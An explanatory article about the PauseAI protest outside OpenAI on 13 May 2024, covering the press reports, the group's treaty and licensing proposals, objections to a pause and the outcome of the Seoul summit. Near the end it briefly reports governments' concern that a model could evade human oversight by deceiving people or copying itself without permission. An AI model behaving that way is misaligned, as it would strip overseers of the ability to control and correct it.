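# The PauseAI protest in San Francisco on 13 May 2024, before the AI Seoul Summit

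## PauseAI, the Seoul summit and the call to protest on 13 May

On Monday 13 May 2024 about a dozen people demonstrated outside the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They were supporting PauseAI, a campaign group that seeks an international pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Its supporters also protested in twelve other countries that day. Governments and AI companies were due to meet eight days later at the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of intergovernmental meetings that Britain had begun the previous November. PauseAI wanted ministers to attend the summit and open talks on a treaty.

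Few sources document the protest. The figure of a dozen comes from *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause*, a report by KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. Gordon (2024) gave the number of countries in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, a TIME report on the London protest. Much of the rest has to come from PauseAI's own web pages, which are not always consistent with one another.

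### The group

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI, the possibility that it might wipe out humanity. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune that this letter inspired PauseAI's name and that the institute is now the group's largest single funder.

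Like the letter, PauseAI called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but it set no time limit. The pause would last until developers could show that such models were safe. It would apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most capable yet built. KQED noted that the group was not asking anyone to stop work on more routine AI products.

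The movement relies largely on volunteers in national chapters and local groups. The American part is a separate organisation, PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, who has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. It is hard to tell how separate it already was in May 2024. Joseph Miller, of PauseAI UK, has since described a move to a federation in which each chapter is a separate legal entity and raises its own money. PauseAI has had little money to spend. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group's appeal to others who work on AI safety, puts its spending since 2023 at about $600,000.

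### The first year of protests

It is not certain which protest was the group's first. *About Us* names a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. But PauseAI's dated list of its protests has Brussels on 23 May 2023, after a protest at Google DeepMind in London that began on 19 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The dated list seems more reliable. Brussels may have been the first protest that Meindertsma organised in person, but that is a guess.

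The San Francisco event was a planned three-day picket at OpenAI's offices on 18th Street. PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* called it the first protest in history to address AI safety, though the London protest a day earlier had a better claim to that title. The organisers chose OpenAI because GPT-4 had put it in the lead, and because they thought it had sped up the whole field by letting outside software connect to its models. They said they had "a lot of respect" for the company and its staff, and argued that the leader in a race is best placed to support a pause. They also asked for an international summit on AI safety, which no government had yet held.

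Over the next nine months the list grew to fifteen entries, six of them in London and two marked as not officially PauseAI's. The most direct forerunner of the 13 May protest was the international protest of Saturday 21 October 2023, eleven days before the first summit opened. A PauseAI press release promised simultaneous protests in eight countries, in San Francisco, London, The Hague, Jerusalem, Melbourne, Ottawa, Berlin and Copenhagen, but the day before the protest organisers told supporters to expect seven locations in six countries. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a newsletter from an allied campaign, confirms that the protests went ahead but gives no turnout.

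On 1 November the group protested with signs at the summit at Bletchley Park in England. PauseAI (2023) praised the British government for organising the meeting but complained that it lacked urgency. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had called a pause premature and did not expect the talks to produce "hard controls".

The last protest before May was again outside OpenAI's headquarters, on the evening of Monday 12 February 2024. Dozens of people gathered with PauseAI and a second group, No AGI, as employees were leaving work. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task a human can.) A month earlier OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and reports that the Pentagon had become a client followed within days. The work reportedly concerned cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and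 No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*. The protesters demanded that OpenAI drop the Pentagon as a client and take no military clients, and they pleaded with its engineers to stop working on advanced AI.

VentureBeat interviewed both organisers. Elmore's argument was mainly about OpenAI's promises rather than weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him. The board did so that November, but he was soon reinstated, and now the company had rewritten its usage policy too. Elmore reasoned that if a company can revise its own limits whenever they become inconvenient, those limits don't restrain it, and regulation has to come from outside. That is a good argument for regulation, but the case for a pause also depends on how dangerous the next models would be.

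PauseAI would accept AGI if developers could make it safe, whereas No AGI opposed building it at all. No AGI's head, Sam Kirchner (VentureBeat spelled the name Kirchener), went on to co-found a third group, Stop AI, in 2024. Both co-founders had been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore told Goldman of having "kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI's rules forbid.

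### From Bletchley to Seoul

PauseAI timed its protests around summits because it believes a pause requires an international treaty, which governments have to meet to negotiate. In its view, AI companies are in a race that none of them can leave on its own, and countries are in a similar race with each other. *Why we need AI Safety Summits* cites two precedents for such a treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on persistent pollutants. The parallel is imperfect, since those treaties dealt with substances already in use and PauseAI wants to stop models that do not yet exist. The group says its primary goal was originally to get one government to host a summit. It points out that Britain announced one within weeks of the first protests, but offers no evidence beyond the timing that the two were connected.

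About 100 people were invited to that first summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its main product was the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risks. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) records that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it. Its description of the dangers is surprisingly close to what protesters were saying outside the gates. In it, the countries and the EU warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or failures of control, and admit that nobody fully understands what those models can do.

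*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is much milder on remedies. Its signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to them, while accepting that each country's approach might differ. The declaration does not limit what a company may train.

Among the more tangible results, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, public bodies with the expertise to examine advanced models, and a panel of experts began work on an international report on the science of AI safety. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, backed a statement on safety testing, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* called the declaration "an important first step"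 but far from enough, because it was not a binding treaty.

The Seoul summit was planned as a smaller meeting than Bletchley. At the first summit, South Korea had agreed only to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, as an interim meeting before France held the next full summit in person a year later. In April 2024 the UK and South Korea announced a format in line with that plan. According to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, heads of government would meet online on the first day, with a few industry leaders invited to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley commitments, and digital ministers would meet in person on the second. PauseAI thought this "rather unambitious". By then France had postponed its own summit until 2025, so Seoul was the only summit left for anyone hoping for treaty talks in 2024.

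Coulter (2024), in *Second global AI safety summit faces tough questions, lower turnout*, reported for Reuters on 29 April that far fewer leaders and ministers planned to take part in the Seoul summit than had gone to Bletchley. The Canadian and Dutch governments said they would not attend, and three senior EU officials in charge of technology were not going either. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, was also staying away and concentrating on the French summit. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, had declined because an injury made flying difficult. Google DeepMind would not confirm whether it would attend.

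Some of these reasons were mundane, but Coulter also reported that attention had moved since Bletchley from existential risk to the data and electricity that AI consumes, and to questions such as copyright and market concentration. That shift was arguably worse for PauseAI than a few absences.

On the day of the protest, KQED, citing Reuters, listed Brazil among the governments that had opted out, but Coulter reported that Brazil was still considering its invitation to the summit, which clashed with a G20 event it was hosting. Neither Brazil nor the Netherlands is among the twenty governments on the list of participants in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit*. Canada is on the list, despite its earlier refusal, as are OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government missing from the list may still have taken part, because the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending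 the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) counts 27 countries, plus the EU, as signatories of the ministers' statement, seven more countries than are on the list.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged in *The AI Seoul Summit* that attendance had fallen, but considered this unremarkable for an event billed as a mini summit.

### How the day grew

An early draft of PauseAI's announcement for the protest named only two cities, San Francisco and Berlin, and gave 13 May as a Saturday, though it was a Monday. The October protest had fallen on a Saturday, and the draft repeats the October protest's demands word for word, so someone most likely copied the old page and changed the date.

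PauseAI would set a date and publish a common list of demands, and supporters could then volunteer to arrange protests in their own cities through the group's server on Discord, a chat platform. In Oregon, for example, Portland Effective Altruism and Rationality's *PauseAI Protest* invited people to make signs in the lobby of an apartment building at 4:30 in the afternoon, march to Pioneer Square, protest for an hour and march back for drinks. The hosts were a local discussion group, not a PauseAI chapter, but they adopted PauseAI's code of conduct, which requires nonviolence and obedience to the law. Countries could also take part without a lasting chapter. Brazil and Norway both had protests on 13 May, but PauseAI does not now list a national chapter in either country.

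By spring, supporters were advertising protests in eight cities. On 13 May, Gordon reported protests in thirteen countries and named six of them: the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. The next day, DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) put the number of cities at 14 and named New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. The two figures are compatible if the United States had two sites, San Francisco and New York, and the other twelve countries had one each. Portland would bring the total to fifteen, if the march there took place and was counted.

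Both totals probably came from the organisers, since no reporter could have visited all the sites. PauseAI's *About Us* also gives thirteen countries, but this is unlikely to be an independent count because it lists the same six as Gordon in the same order. None of the three accounts names the other seven.

Gordon and DailyAI don't give a total turnout either. Gordon saw about 20 people in London, outside the government department responsible for technology, and KQED reported a dozen in San Francisco. If turnout was similar elsewhere, between 170 and 280 people protested across the fourteen cities. This is a very rough guess, and it could be too high, because London and San Francisco are large cities with active PauseAI supporters and may well have drawn more people than most.

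It is also unclear who organised the San Francisco protest. KQED quoted Liron Shapira as a PauseAI spokesperson but named no organiser. PauseAI US is the most likely organiser, but this is an inference from the February protest at the same company, where Elmore led the group's side.

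## The demonstration outside OpenAI and how it was reported

### Monday morning in the Mission District

Two local reporters covered the protest. Joe Fitzgerald Rodriguez wrote the KQED story, which went online just after four that afternoon. Phan (2024) wrote a few lines about the protest in *OpenAI launches new AI model GPT-4o, a conversational digital personal assistant*, an article for the television station ABC7 dated the next day. Most of the little that is known about the scene comes from these two articles.

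The protesters stood outside OpenAI's headquarters in the Mission District on Monday morning, holding signs. KQED quoted two of the signs: "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience" and "When in doubt, pause." Liron Shapira spoke for PauseAI in both articles. OpenAI did not reply to KQED's request for comment. The protest was probably quiet, since neither reporter describes a march, an arrest or an argument with an employee.

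The exact location is uncertain because neither article gives a street address. In 2023 PauseAI sent picketers to 3180 18th Street. The group's page on the Effective Altruism Forum lists an undated past event at another OpenAI address, 575 Florida Street, in the same postal district.

KQED summed up the protesters' message as a call for engineers to do more to reduce the risks of their technology, but the first sign went further and told them to leave. The reasoning seems to be that OpenAI cannot build more powerful models without its engineers. In a post on X that DailyAI quoted, PauseAI argued that AGI was not inevitable, since it "requires hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks". The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, a podcast interview with the head of PauseAI US, has a section headed "If You Care About AI Safety Don't Work For The AGI Companies". The February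 protesters had made much the same appeal. An obvious risk is that only the most worried engineers would leave, so the remaining staff would be less concerned about safety.

The organisers may also have approved the sign. PauseAI US later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged...*, that its organisers check signs at protests and sometimes turn away those with words or images that could suggest violence, such as blood. If the same rules applied in May, an organiser had seen the call to resign and allowed it.

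Shapira's message was gentler. "We are not anti-technology," he told Phan, adding that the group loved that GPT could be useful. But he thought it was too soon for superhuman intelligence, because making it safe would take more research. He told KQED that AI companies were only "a few more steps of progress" away from systems smarter than humanity, that nobody would know how to control them, and that there would then be no turning back. If there would be no turning back, waiting for more research makes sense even when the danger is uncertain. The urgency depends on how many steps are left, and neither article gives his evidence that there are only a few.

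### Why OpenAI

San Francisco was an unusual site for a day of protest aimed at ministers. OpenAI is the only company that any of the reports names as a protest site.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was also headquartered in San Francisco, but neither KQED nor Phan mentions a protest there. PauseAI's own pages don't indicate a protest at a second company either. Its draft announcement listed San Francisco without a meeting place and referred people to Discord for details. In PauseAI's index of its web pages, the titles for earlier protests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft include the company's name, but the single page for all the 13 May protests has no company in its title. Nobody described most of the other protest sites, so protesters may have visited a company elsewhere in the world.

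None of these accounts explains why the San Francisco protesters chose OpenAI in May 2024. The best guide is PauseAI's case for the 2023 picket, which rested on OpenAI's lead, its plugins (links to outside software) and its "perfect position" to support a pause. A company that is behind can object that stopping would put it further behind, but a leader has less of an excuse. Since PauseAI did not expect any company to stop alone, it could reasonably want only OpenAI's public support for a pause that applied to everyone.

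These reasons were probably weaker by 2024, and habit and convenience may have mattered as much as argument. Plugins were no longer new, and Phan mentioned OpenAI alongside Google and Meta as companies that were all building increasingly powerful models. Still, OpenAI made ChatGPT, the product that most people associated with AI, and PauseAI's supporters already knew the location. Up to February 2024, OpenAI was the only company to appear twice on PauseAI's list of protests. The group had also protested in June 2023 at the Melbourne convention centre where Sam Altman was due to give a talk.

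The tone had hardened since the respectful words of 2023. Now at least one protester was asking OpenAI's staff to resign.

### A dozen or dozens

KQED put the crowd at "about a dozen", while Phan put it at "dozens", which literally means at least 24. Neither reporter explained where the number came from.

Several things could explain the difference. The protest was on a Monday morning, so some supporters may have stayed only briefly because of work, and the number present may have depended on when a reporter arrived. Phan may have counted bystanders or relied on an organiser's estimate. "Dozens" could also be a slip for "a dozen". VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* had used "dozens" for the February protest, and a reporter looking up earlier coverage could have copied the word.

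KQED's figure of "about a dozen" is better supported. The protest was the main subject of its story, which came out the same day, and the figure is at least an attempt at a count. Phan mentions the size of the crowd only in passing. A dozen is also more consistent with the turnout in London, where Gordon saw only about 20 people.

KQED's reporter may not have been at the protest. The only picture with the story is an Associated Press photograph of a phone showing the OpenAI logo, taken in Boston in March 2023, and Shapira could have given his quotes by telephone. ABC7 is a television station and may well have sent a camera, so its footage could show how many people attended. PauseAI's list of milestones gives the number of countries for May 2024 but no turnout for any city. A dozen people for most of the morning, and perhaps 20 at the busiest point, seems a reasonable guess.

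### A product launch on the same morning

While the protesters were outside, OpenAI was presenting GPT-4o in a YouTube livestream. The new model could take in text, images and sound and hold a spoken conversation. According to Phan, the presenters had it help with a maths problem, give advice on code, tell a bedtime story and detect users' emotions. OpenAI was making it free to all users.

GPT-4o was a modest step towards superhuman intelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told viewers that it had the intelligence of GPT-4 but was much faster. According to a newsletter from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, GPT-4o was significantly faster and cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, the previous flagship, but "only slightly more sophisticated".

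The protest most likely fell on the same day as OpenAI's product announcement by coincidence. PauseAI had chosen a day shortly before the summit, and its draft announcement does not mention a new OpenAI product. The timing was still awkward, because the protesters had come to warn about models that did not exist yet, while the news that morning was about a friendly voice assistant.

Phan's article is a product story of about twenty short paragraphs, three of which cover the protest. Those three begin "Not everyone is on board with the changes", which makes the demonstration look like a reaction to GPT-4o. Phan does not mention Seoul or a treaty. Ahmed Banafa, a technology expert at San José State University who is enthusiastic about the new model, gets more space than Shapira. He called the free release "a smart move" because it would bring OpenAI more training data.

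KQED gave the protesters much better coverage, although its headline mentions the launch first. The story opens with the protesters and gives the launch a single paragraph. It reports Shapira's hope that regulators in Seoul would establish that companies have no right to decide on their own to release ever more advanced AI. It also includes a statement from Joep Meindertsma calling for an international treaty.

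The launch may also have brought the protest some attention. ABC7 might not have covered a small group holding signs on an ordinary Monday, and three paragraphs in a story about ChatGPT could have reached more people than a whole article about PauseAI. But those readers learned very little about what the group wanted.

In February the protesters had been luckier, because they were protesting OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, which was in the news. PauseAI's press page labels six reports as coverage of that demonstration and lists only one, DailyAI's, for the 13 May protest. The actual difference was smaller, because the page omits the KQED and ABC7 reports on the May protest and TIME's report from London.

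### The view from outside San Francisco

Gordon's report for TIME appeared about 15 minutes after KQED's, so neither is likely to have drawn on the other. Gordon was in London. DailyAI, an online publication about AI, summarised the whole day on 14 May, using PauseAI's website and its post on X, and quoted no individual protester. The four reports have little content in common.

| Report | Place described | Turnout | GPT-4o launch | Seoul summit | Protests elsewhere |
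|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQED | San Francisco | About a dozen | One paragraph | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Phan | San Francisco | "Dozens" | Main subject | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Gordon | London | 20 or so | Not mentioned | Yes | Thirteen countries |
| DailyAI | No single place | Not given | Briefly | Yes | 14 cities |

Local coverage in San Francisco did not mention that the demonstration was part of an international protest, and TIME and DailyAI did not report that anyone had protested outside OpenAI.

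Only the London coverage gives individual protesters' reasons for attending. Gordon heard them chant "stop the race, it's not safe" and asked several why they had come. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had seen demand for freelance work fall since ChatGPT appeared, but she mainly feared more dangerous future models. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate who gave a speech, accused AI companies of treating workers badly and stealing other people's work to train their models. Anthony Bailey thought that the systems people could most easily lose control of were also the most profitable, so companies would build them unless something deterred them. The San Francisco protesters may have had equally mixed motives, but there is no way to tell because the local articles quote only the group's spokesperson.

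Gordon was also the only one of the four to quote somebody who rejected the protesters' fears. The quote came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had told Wired the previous December that people were "exploiting the fear about the technology". KQED did try to get OpenAI's side. Phan's article quotes an expert about the product, but not about the protest.

All three reports that discussed PauseAI's aims in any detail contain errors or loose wording. KQED wrote that industry leaders would discuss commitments made in the previous year's declaration, but only governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration. DailyAI wondered whether "sit-ins, placards, and handing out leaflets" would be enough, though no other report describes a sit-in.

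KQED's most important mistake was reporting that PauseAI wanted to halt work on systems "more powerful than ChatGPT". The group's threshold was GPT-4, as DailyAI reported and PauseAI states on its Effective Altruism Forum page. Gordon was also imprecise, treating ChatGPT as a frontier model and giving no threshold, but did include a condition KQED left out, that development could continue if companies first let outsiders test their models thoroughly for safety.

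The distinction changes what the protesters were asking for. ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI can change the model behind it. Until that week, free users generally got GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. Anyone who took KQED literally and had the free version in mind would have thought PauseAI objected even to GPT-4, which had been on sale for over a year. A limit defined by ChatGPT would also have risen whenever OpenAI improved the product, as it was doing that morning.

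## What the protesters asked of governments and of AI companies

### Three requests

PauseAI's draft announcement for 13 May made separate requests of policymakers, AI companies and the people invited to the Seoul summit. PauseAI asked policymakers not to let companies build a superintelligence, an AI system more capable than humans at practically every mental task. It wanted regulations and hardware restrictions to apply before training starts, because a new capability is very hard to contain once it exists. A trained model is a set of files, so anyone who steals or leaks it can pass on copies. PauseAI accepted that legislation takes time, but told lawmakers to "work as if your life depends on it".

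PauseAI asked less of companies than of governments. It thought many companies were scared of AI but could not stop competing to build it, so it asked them only to say publicly that they supported a pause in principle. It asked the summit's guests to put safety ahead of economic growth.

PauseAI had already reused the October protest's wording once, at Bletchley Park. No government had granted any of the requests since, so repeating them was reasonable. But the old list did not mention a treaty, which the group wanted most from the Seoul summit. That demand appears in PauseAI's longer policy proposal, which the draft linked to, and in Joep Meindertsma's statement to KQED.

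The draft explained the urgency by citing average estimates of 9% to 40% for the chance that AI destroys humanity, and it called this outcome "likely". That word is too strong because these estimates are all below 50%, though a 9% risk of extinction would be reason enough for drastic measures.

### From a race to a treaty

PauseAI argues for a treaty because if one company stops training, its rivals overtake it and the danger remains. Even a company that fears its own work therefore has a reason to continue. The open letter of March 2023 had tested this argument. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, counted more than 30,000 signatures, yet no leading laboratory paused.

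A government can solve the problem within its borders by making every company stop at once, but governments then face much the same choice. A country that develops AI gets large benefits, while the risks fall on the whole world, so each country has a reason to carry on and hope that the others hold back. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* describes this as a tragedy of the commons. This is why the protesters wanted a treaty, which ministers would have to negotiate and which would penalise countries that broke it. Meindertsma told KQED that the 22 people he expected in the room in Seoul were the only ones with the power to stop the race.

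The weakest step in PauseAI's argument is the claim that no country will stop alone. PauseAI (2024) argues that individual countries "can and should" pause now, especially the United States, or even just California, because almost all the leading companies are there. If so, one government could stop most of those companies without a treaty, at least for a while. PauseAI answers that nobody will give up a competitive advantage "for a long time" unless others do the same. But on its page about the risks of a pause, it also warns that a national pause might be worse than none if it let a less responsible country develop AGI first. The two positions are compatible only if the national pause is short and a treaty follows quickly.

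PauseAI thinks that economic sanctions may be enough as penalties, but that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. None of the four news reports on the May protests mentioned this.

The Montreal Protocol and the Stockholm Convention, PauseAI's two precedents, show that countries will accept binding limits on profitable products. But both treaties can work despite some cheating. A factory that secretly makes a banned refrigerant slightly delays the recovery of the ozone layer, whereas a single secret superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a pause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a later proposal for a ban on superintelligence, raises this problem with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons.

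The Seoul summit was unlikely to produce such a treaty. It lasted only two days, and PauseAI had suggested that delegates study AI safety before they arrived, then spend a few more days on it at the summit before negotiating. At the summit, they would start with neural networks and move on to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

PauseAI later became less confident in ordinary diplomacy. In October 2024 it still wanted every member of the United Nations to sign the treaty. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) complained that treaty-making was slow and prone to vetoes, and called for a faster process that no single country could block.

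### An agency to license training

The treaty would set up an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to PauseAI, the agency would approve large training runs in advance and model releases after testing, and would hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

The proposed international agency was the least radical part of the plan. DailyAI noted that Sam Altman had suggested something similar. In a statement the day before the summit, the Future of Life Institute (2024) hoped that the Seoul and Paris summits would "pave the way for an international agency on AI".

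PauseAI's version would have had unusually wide powers. The group gave one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) as an example of the size at which a developer would need approval to train a model. Many models of that size run on an ordinary laptop. KQED was right that PauseAI did not want to pause routine AI products, but developers of quite modest models would still have needed a licence.

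The agency could permit models more powerful than GPT-4 only if somebody could guarantee their safety. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case the pause would never end. The group thinks even a safe superintelligence would need strong democratic control, because it would be too powerful for one company or country.

Inspectors would look for secret training mainly by tracking specialised chips. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* points to three near-monopolies in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan is the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia is the only designer of the most advanced graphics processors. Nvidia's position matters less because Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, but Google also depends on outside manufacturers,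 so its chips could still be tracked. PauseAI also proposes inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and offering incentives to whistleblowers.

### Would the pause have covered GPT-4o?

In its proposal of 9 October 2024, PauseAI counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 10¹² (a trillion) parameters;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic;
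- its expected capabilities exceed those of GPT-4.

The same definition probably applied in May. PauseAI's page on the risks of a pause has the same three conditions and, judging by the numbering of the group's website previews, is older than the draft announcement. The passage that DailyAI quoted from the proposal on 14 May also matches the October text word for word.

OpenAI published neither GPT-4o's size nor the amount of computing used to train it, so it is unclear whether the model exceeded PauseAI's limits on either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, has estimated that training the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice PauseAI's limit. If that is right, even GPT-4, which was supposed to define the limit, exceeded it, and so would a successor trained on a similar scale. GPT-4o was faster and cheaper to run, which suggests a smaller model, but a smaller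 model can take just as much computing to train.

It is harder to say whether GPT-4o met the capability condition. Mira Murati, in a remark Phan quoted, described GPT-4o as having "GPT-4 level intelligence", which would not exceed GPT-4's. But OpenAI reported that the model scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for the original GPT-4. The improvement is small, but PauseAI did not require a large one. The condition also concerns how capable people expect a model to be before it is trained. PauseAI does not specify whose expectation counts, and a developer would have an interest in predicting low capability.

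The pause would most likely have covered GPT-4o, mainly because of the computing limit, though OpenAI could have disputed this. PauseAI's 2025 proposal would leave less room for dispute because it uses a fixed score of 86% on MMLU instead of a comparison with GPT-4. Many cheap models now exceed that score, so a rule meant for frontier models would also cover much of the ordinary market.

OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o by 13 May, so a pause on training that began that day would have come too late to stop it. Only PauseAI's rule on release could still have applied, and it would have required independent testers to find no dangerous capabilities before release. GPT-4o, a voice assistant at about GPT-4's level, might well have passed. Gordon reported that outside testing was the condition for continuing, which is close to this rule. For training, PauseAI wanted a guarantee of safety and warned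 against relying fully on tests.

### Companies and their engineers

PauseAI based its request to companies on a May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it, along with hundreds of scientists. PauseAI argued that people who sign such a statement should also say that they would prefer not to build the technology if they had the option. A company could easily say this, since supporting a pause in principle would not oblige it to stop before its rivals did. Such support could still help, because ministers would find it harder to dismiss a pause that the industry said it would accept.

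The sign telling engineers to quit OpenAI asked for a much bigger sacrifice, but it was consistent with the request to companies. PauseAI could sensibly want management to endorse a pause and staff to refuse to work without one, because engineers can quit even if their company can't leave the race on its own.

The two messages fit less well as a strategy. If engineers left only OpenAI, its competitors would move ahead and might hire them, which is the same problem PauseAI sees in a company pausing alone. Engineers who resign also can't press management from inside to support a pause. Resignations would fit PauseAI's argument better if they spread across all the leading companies, or if they were public enough to persuade politicians. The other sign KQED quoted, "When in doubt, pause", is closer to the official request.

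Liron Shapira told Phan that the protesters did not oppose technology in general. In an older FAQ, PauseAI described most of its members as techno-optimists and said that almost all existing AI would remain legal. A reader who defended the group in a comment under Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* called it "anti-AGI" rather than anti-AI, which goes further than PauseAI's official position that AGI is acceptable if it is safe.

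PauseAI's long-term plans are harder to reconcile with Shapira's reassurance. The group expects training a superintelligence to eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less. To prepare for this, PauseAI would consider limits on publishing more efficient algorithms and on improving computer hardware, including new kinds of chip and quantum computers. It would also ban training on copyrighted material, partly because this would slow progress. These measures would affect much work unrelated to frontier models.

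### Objections to a pause

In 2023, people worried about AI debated a pause at length. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, there was some agreement that a pause should be a government ban on frontier models, such as those trained with more computing than GPT-4, enforced by monitoring chips. They disagreed about whether it could work, whether it would do any good, and when it should begin and end.

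A limit on large training runs misses small developers, which is one reason to doubt that the pause could work. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a model below the limit might eventually be as dangerous as one above it. PauseAI added the capability condition for this reason, and it also supports a pause on the relevant algorithms. But it admits that software is harder to trace than hardware and that capabilities are hard to predict before training. Its main reassurance is that private groups probably couldn't train an AGI in secret until at least a decade after the big companies could, though it gives no calculation for that estimate.

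More recently, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would combine limits on training with legal bans on dangerous research. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

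Better hardware could also make a pause risky to lift. Nora Belrose, whose objection PauseAI quotes, noted that the computing power available for a given price had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a training run that costs $16 million now would cost $1 million in ten years. If governments lifted a pause all at once, developers could use the accumulated improvements immediately, and AI might advance in a sudden jump instead of in steps that people could study. PauseAI replies that it would restrict hardware too and would not lift the pause until developers knew how to build safe AI. This answers the objection only if governments keep the pause in place that long.

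Another objection is that a pause would delay the benefits of AI or lose them altogether. Yann LeCun, whom Gordon quoted as a critic, expected AI to "bring a lot of benefits to the world" and worried about scaring people away from it. PauseAI does not deny the benefits, but argues that the risk of catastrophe is already large enough to outweigh what would be lost by waiting, and that most AI could continue during a pause. The strength of this argument depends almost entirely on how likely catastrophe is. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near 9%, waiting is easy to justify, but at one in a million a long delay in medical research would be hard to defend. Requiring proof of safety before ending the pause is also very demanding, since few complex technologies are provably safe.

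Some people who accept the danger would still prefer to pause later, because more advanced models may be better subjects for safety research, and a pause may be easier to achieve and more useful once the danger is closer. PauseAI answers with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that when a deadline is uncertain, people should act as if it were the earliest one possible. An early pause would also leave some margin for imperfect enforcement. This reply is strong if pausing too late would be much worse than pausing too early, as it would be if the result were extinction. It is weaker if governments will tolerate only one pause and might use it too soon.

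PauseAI would also let the agency approve some larger training runs so that researchers could learn from them. But approval requires assurance that the model is safe, and researchers may need the model to produce that assurance.

The objection that has gained most force since the protest is that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, without training a larger model. The total computing used in training is therefore a poorer proxy for a model's power than it was in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute could reasonably defend it as a good one. PauseAI had partly anticipated this, since its page on the risks of a pause also supports restrictions on "runtime improvements". The agency could also test a model again before approving a new way of running it. Chip tracking would still be useful, because data centres need advanced chips both to train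 and to run models, but inspectors would have to monitor everyday use as well as look for a few enormous training runs.

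## What Seoul produced, and the dispute over small protests

### A summit without a treaty

At the AI Seoul Summit, which ended on 22 May 2024, governments signed statements much like the Bletchley Declaration, with more detail about the risks and slightly more about what to do. They did not agree to a treaty, a plan to negotiate one or any limit on AI training.

On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration. PauseAI had wanted them to put safety ahead of economic growth. In the text that the Australian government published, they instead call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals".

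Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. They acknowledged that a model could pose severe risks if it was able to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. PauseAI already had a threshold that it wanted governments to enforce.

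Canada and the Netherlands both signed the ministers' statement, although their governments had said in April that they would not attend. Their signatures were a small part of what the protesters wanted, but there is no evidence that the protests changed either government's mind. China, which had backed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign, and a treaty to end a race between countries would achieve much less without it.

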